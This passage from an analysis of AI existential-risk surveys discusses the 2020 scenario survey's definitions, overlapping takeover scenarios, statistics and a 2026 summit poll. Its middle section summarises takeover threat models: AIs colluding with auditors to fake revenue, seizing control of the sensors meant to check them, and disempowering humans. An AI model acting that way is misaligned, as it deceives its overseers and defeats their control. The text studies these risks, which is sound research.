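As Alexander noted, that is a big difference in relative terms, but it explains little of the disagreement. Suppose half the respondents worked in policy and all gave a scenario 10%, while the other half did technical work and all gave it 15%. Everyone would be 2.5 points from the mean, but the smallest mean absolute deviation in the survey was 9 points. Most of the disagreement must therefore have been between people in the same field. It is also unclear whether respondents' fields influenced their views or their views influenced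 their choice of field, because someone worried about war may choose to work on policy for that reason.

### Moving away from "Superintelligence"

Sixty-nine percent of respondents said they had lowered their estimate for the "Superintelligence" scenario since their first year in AI safety or governance.

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett warned against reading this result as a verdict on Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's argument. Respondents might have come to think that one of the other scenarios would probably happen first, while still finding a sudden leap in AI capabilities as plausible as before.

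The warning is worth taking seriously because, according to Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, almost all of the other scenarios had become prominent only in the previous four years or so. A researcher who joined the field before then knew of one well-developed story about how AI could ruin the future, and may have given it most of the probability. Once there were five or six, the first story's conditional probability would almost have to fall, even if its absolute probability did not. The 69% also depends on people's memories of what they believed, sometimes many years earlier.

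Alexander had expected timing to matter even more. He thought war and misuse would rank above "Superintelligence", because people could use AI to destroy the world before anyone built the machines that the more futuristic scenarios require. He was surprised that they ranked about equally.

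## What the definition and the overlapping scenarios do to the results

Each conditional probability in the survey is a share of the total chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI. If two respondents counted different events towards that total, their shares don't measure quite the same thing. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett counted every existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by handling AI differently, and a LessWrong reader gave an example that shows how broad this definition is.

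In the reader's example, nobody has built artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can do almost any intellectual work people can) by 2050, and a nuclear war that year causes an existential catastrophe. An aligned AGI built in time would have prevented the war. Read literally, the definition counts this as a catastrophe due to AI, although AI played no part in it. It would also count an engineered pandemic, or any other disaster that a good enough AI could have stopped.

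One of the survey's authors replied in the LessWrong comments on *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* that the team had meant to include such cases but should have made this clear in the instructions. Daniel Filan, who had taken the survey, remembered being unsure whether to count them. Schuett called the criticism justified. His best guess was that most participants never thought of such cases and that the results were probably not distorted much, though he accepted that Filan's comment was evidence against this.

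Filan's uncertainty is understandable, because the general definition covers the war of 2050 but none of the three examples listed under it clearly does. AI neither causes the war nor contributes to it, and "suboptimal use of AI" does not naturally describe not having built it.

A literal reading changes the division between scenarios as well as the total. The survey's war scenario covers only catastrophes that would not have occurred without developments in AI, so the war of 2050 has to go under "other scenarios". Suppose a researcher sees a 10% chance of a catastrophe that AI helps to cause, including 2% for "Superintelligence", and a further 5% chance of one that AI could have prevented but did not help to cause.

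| | Leaving out the preventable cases | Counting them |
|---|---|---|
| Overall probability | 10% | 15% |
| Conditional probability of "Superintelligence" | 2/10 = 20% | 2/15 ≈ 13% |
| Conditional probability of the preventable cases | 0% | 5/15 ≈ 33% |

The researcher believes the same things in both columns, so some of the high average for "other scenarios" may come from people who read the definition literally. Schuett is probably right that few respondents did this, because a respondent has to think of a case before counting it.

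Another LessWrong reader objected to the breadth itself, calling it "a really bad conflation" of too much AI with too little. Preventing the war of 2050 would have meant building AGI sooner, whereas preventing a takeover might mean building it later or never. The reader argued that a figure covering both can't be used to decide whether to shut down AI research or fund more of it.

One of the authors replied that in both cases different decisions about AI could have prevented the catastrophe, and that the survey was not about remedies. This is a fair defence of the overall question but a weaker one of the scenarios, because the team wanted to help researchers choose which scenarios to study, and a war that AI had nothing to do with is not really an AI risk scenario.

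### Where the scenarios run together

Schuett singled out another weakness, that the scenarios are not mutually exclusive. The questionnaire's exclusions removed some of the overlap, but none separated war from AI takeover.

Those two can easily happen together. In Clarke and Martin's account of part 2, the AI systems' takeover becomes irreversible while the world is unusually vulnerable, for instance during a conflict between states. If AI had made that conflict worse, a respondent could blame either the war or the AIs. Under the war description, the immediate cause must be deliberate human action, but a catastrophe that involves both nuclear weapons and AIs seizing power may not have a single immediate cause.

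The takeover scenarios are also hard to tell apart. In *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios*, Clarke and Martin compared seven of them by whether AI capabilities jump suddenly, whether one system takes over or many do, and what kind of misalignment causes the takeover. With *outer* misalignment, a system pursues the objective it was trained on, but that objective rewards the wrong behaviour. With *inner* misalignment, the system ends up with a different goal from the one it was trained on. They compare this with evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but produced people who care about many other things.

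The last column of the table sets their descriptions against the survey's wording.

| Scenario | Progress | Systems | Misalignment | Closest survey option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | Sudden | One | Outer or inner | "Superintelligence" |
| Flash economy | Sudden | Many | Outer | Unclear |
| "What failure looks like", part 1 | Gradual | Many | Outer | Part 1 |
| Another (outer) alignment failure story | Gradual | Many | Outer | Part 1 or part 2 |
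| Production Web | Gradual | Many | Outer | Part 1 or part 2 |
| "What failure looks like", part 2 | Gradual | Many | Inner | Part 2 |
| Soft takeoff leading to decisive strategic advantage | Gradual | One | Outer or inner | "Superintelligence" or part 2 |

The three gradual scenarios with outer misalignment differ mainly in degree. Clarke and Martin compare the training objective to a window through which an AI sees the world. The window is made up of human feedback and statistics such as unemployment, and training favours AIs that make the view look good. In part 1, the window is so large that the view looks good only if the world stays fairly pleasant. They put the chance that the AIs leave some humans alone in that scenario at perhaps 50:50.

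In Christiano's later "Another (outer) alignment failure story", a factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. People fix each such problem with more sensors or new penalties, and feel safe for a while. But controlling the sensors eventually becomes much easier for the AIs than improving the world, and they kill or disempower everyone who could interfere. The AIs in Andrew Critch's "Production Web" are trained only to maximise output, and they use up things that people need and machines don't, such as drinking water and oxygen.

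In the survey's wording, part 1 combines easy-to-measure goals with the loss of *some* human influence. In Christiano's later story and Critch's, both published after the survey, the goals are of the same kind but humans lose everything, as in part 2. A respondent who already had a similar story in mind could have chosen part 1 for the cause, part 2 for the outcome, or "other scenarios" because neither part fitted.

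"Flash economy", also by Critch, is even harder to place. Several AIs become superintelligent within months, agree to divide up the Earth, then run its industries until the resources humans depend on are gone. The speed fits "Superintelligence", but that option allows only one system. Daniel Kokotajlo's "soft takeoff" scenario has one winner but no sudden jump. One AI among many buys more computing hardware, improves itself and pulls ahead until it can defeat all opposition.

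Clarke and Martin read the descriptions respondents had written under "other scenarios" and found that at least a few were explicitly variations on the three takeover options. They concluded that their post covered between 50% and 75% of the probability respondents had assigned, and probably closer to 50%. The lower figure is roughly the combined mean for the three takeover options, and the upper figure adds all 25 points from "other scenarios", leaving out only war and misuse.

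The published total for AI takeover is therefore better read as a minimum. "Other scenarios" also contains fewer unstudied dangers than readers might infer from its 25%. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett report that most of the scenarios people described there had no public write-up, but a new variant of a familiar takeover story is a smaller gap in the research than a danger nobody has studied.

### What readers took from the numbers

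Alexander concluded in *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* that even people who work on aligning AI mostly give a low probability, about 10%, to unaligned AI causing human extinction. But the survey's median of 10% also covers war, misuse and catastrophes short of extinction, and many respondents worked on governance, not alignment.

Anyone with consistent views must consider extinction from unaligned AI no more likely than existential catastrophe from AI of any kind. The median for Alexander's claim should therefore be 10% or less. His conclusion that the typical researcher gives such extinction a low probability still holds, but the figure he gives is probably too high.

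It is tempting to correct the number by multiplying the median overall probability (10%) by the median share for AI takeover (50%), which gives 5%. But medians can't be multiplied in this way, as three invented respondents show:

| | Overall probability | Share for takeover | Probability of takeover catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| First respondent | 2% | 50% | 1% |
| Second respondent | 10% | 20% | 2% |
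| Third respondent | 60% | 90% | 54% |
| *Median* | *10%* | *50%* | *2%* |

The right figure here is 2%, not 5%. Getting the real one would require multiplying each respondent's own answers before taking the median. Even that would give only the probability of a takeover catastrophe, and humans may survive in part 1 of "What failure looks like".

In a 2023 comment on the EA Forum copy of *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Maxime Riché compared fields of work by matching each scenario with a field that might make it less likely. He wrote that the results, taken at face value, implied that improving cooperation was only half as important as the hard version of AI alignment, and that partial or "naive" alignment was just as important. The ratios stayed similar when he assumed that some scenarios would happen before others.

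Clarke doubted that the results could support this, because respondents were very uncertain, the scenarios overlapped, and fields don't correspond to scenarios one to one. Better cooperation, for example, would probably make both war and catastrophic misalignment less likely. He also thought that comparing whole fields made little sense and that comparing specific plans would be much more useful.

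Riché answered that uncertainty is a reason to spread effort over several fields and look for better estimates, but not to throw out existing estimates unless more reliable ones are available. He thought the takeover scenarios overlapped fairly little with war and misuse. He accepted that a more precise model would help and that specific comparisons are better, but said broad ones take far less work. He then asked whether the survey at least suggests that technical alignment, governance, cooperation and work against misuse are all within a factor of ten of each other in importance. By importance he meant only the size of the problem, not how neglected it is or how easy it is to make progress on it.

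For the broadest split, the mean estimates are well within a factor of ten of each other. The mean was 49% for takeover and 26% for war and misuse. Even if all of "other scenarios" and half of war and misuse were counted as takeover, the split would be 87% to 13%, a ratio of less than seven.

Neither of them raised the problem that the published averages give every respondent equal weight, whether that person thinks catastrophe is likely or almost impossible. Suppose one researcher puts the overall probability at 2% and attributes 80% of it to war, while another puts it at 60% and attributes 10% to war. The average share for war is 45%. But the first researcher sees a 1.6% chance of catastrophe through war and the second a 6% chance. These average 3.8%, which is only about 12% of the average overall probability of 31%.

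The size of a problem depends on this second kind of average. If the most pessimistic respondents worried mainly about takeover, its share of the expected risk would be well above 49%, and if they worried mainly about war or misuse, it would be lower. The published results don't show which scenarios those respondents worried about most. Clarke's point about fields and scenarios also applies, because we can't infer from a large share for war how far work on cooperation could reduce that risk.

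Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher, summarised Bensinger's survey just before this one in an issue of his Alignment Newsletter (Shah (2021), in *[AN #152]: How we’ve overestimated few-shot learning capabilities*). He called Bensinger's numbers "ridiculously non-robust" and asked readers not to cite them as experts predicting a 30% chance of doom. He added that the disagreement over scenarios in this survey was one more reason not to take those numbers too seriously.

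This doesn't follow automatically, since people can agree on how likely something is while disagreeing about how it will happen. But the reasons behind their numbers matter. Two engineers might both say that a bridge has a 20% chance of collapsing, one worried only about the cables and the other only about the foundations, with each thinking the other's worry is groundless. The chance of collapse is 36% if both are right about the part they fear and the two dangers are independent, but close to zero if both are right to dismiss the other's fear.

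So Shah has a good reason to trust the agreed figure less, but not to replace it with a lower one. The same is true of the overall probabilities that Clarke, Carlier and Schuett collected, which came from the same people who disagreed about the scenarios.

### The February 2026 survey

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leaders in existential risk work. Before the 2026 summit, the organisers asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Fifty-nine people agreed to let the organisers publish their answers, which ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25% and a mean of 34%.

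Those figures look like a sharp rise since 2020, but the questions differed in almost every respect.

| | August 2020 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 75 AI safety and governance researchers | 59 summit attendees |
| Outcome | Extinction, or permanent loss of most of humanity's potential | Extinction or permanent human disempowerment |
| Cause | AI, broadly defined | Any |
| Period | Any time / next 50 years | Before 2100 |
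| Median | 10% / 5% | 25% |
| Mean | 23% / 12% | 34% |

The 2026 question did not name AI as the cause, and one respondent mentioned nuclear war when explaining an answer. Each survey may also count outcomes that the other does not. The 2020 survey counted a permanent dictatorship as an existential catastrophe, but it is unclear whether humans are "disempowered" when one of them holds all the power. Some 2026 respondents counted outcomes that they did not consider disastrous. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad.

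The organisers also asked whether the community should give various problems more or fewer resources, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). AI-enabled human takeover, in which people use AI to seize power and perhaps set up a permanent authoritarian state, had the strongest support. Forty-three of the 59 respondents (73%) wanted more resources for it, and the mean score was +0.78. Misaligned AI takeover had a mean of −0.14, and this slight lean towards fewer resources came almost entirely from people who expected AGI after 2032. Those who expected it sooner leaned towards more.

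In the 2020 survey, AI-enabled human takeover would mostly have come under misuse, together with terrorism. Respondents were asked where *additional* resources should go, so their answers don't show that they now think human takeover is more likely than misaligned AI takeover. Someone who considers misaligned AI the greatest danger might still think that human takeover has received too little attention. One respondent said their answers were mainly about neglect.

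A critic on the EA Forum thought the organisers had selected attendees heavily for one cluster of views, common in effective altruism circles, that accounted for perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. The organisers' reading list included widely read memos in which prominent people from that cluster argued for giving priority to human takeover. He concluded that polling the attendees and announcing that the field's leaders agreed created an echo chamber.

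An organiser accepted that the selection was real but thought the critic overstated the memos' influence. Attendees' votes had soon decided which memos were most prominent, and some that the organisers had highlighted at first did poorly. Many people had probably answered before reading the memos, though the organiser did not have full data on this. Comparing early answers with late ones would be a simple test of the memos' influence, but it would not address the complaint about invitations. Another commenter pointed out that several other groups also care about existential risk, including MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development, and academic machine learning researchers. An attendee thought about half of the groups on that commenter's list were decently represented.

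Opinion may well have become more pessimistic between 2020 and 2026, but we can't tell from these two surveys, because they put different questions to different groups of people. Bensinger's second question had a median of 30% in May 2021, only nine months after Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's respondents had given 10%. A 15-point gap between the 2020 and 2026 surveys is therefore unsurprising, even if nobody changed their mind. To measure a trend, researchers would have to ask similarly chosen people the same question again.

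There is even less data to compare with the scenario results. Field (2025) wrote in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that data on which scenarios experts find most plausible were still lacking. In a separate survey, Field gave each AI expert one of four short readings, three of them warnings about advanced technology, and found no significant difference in how the readings affected their views.
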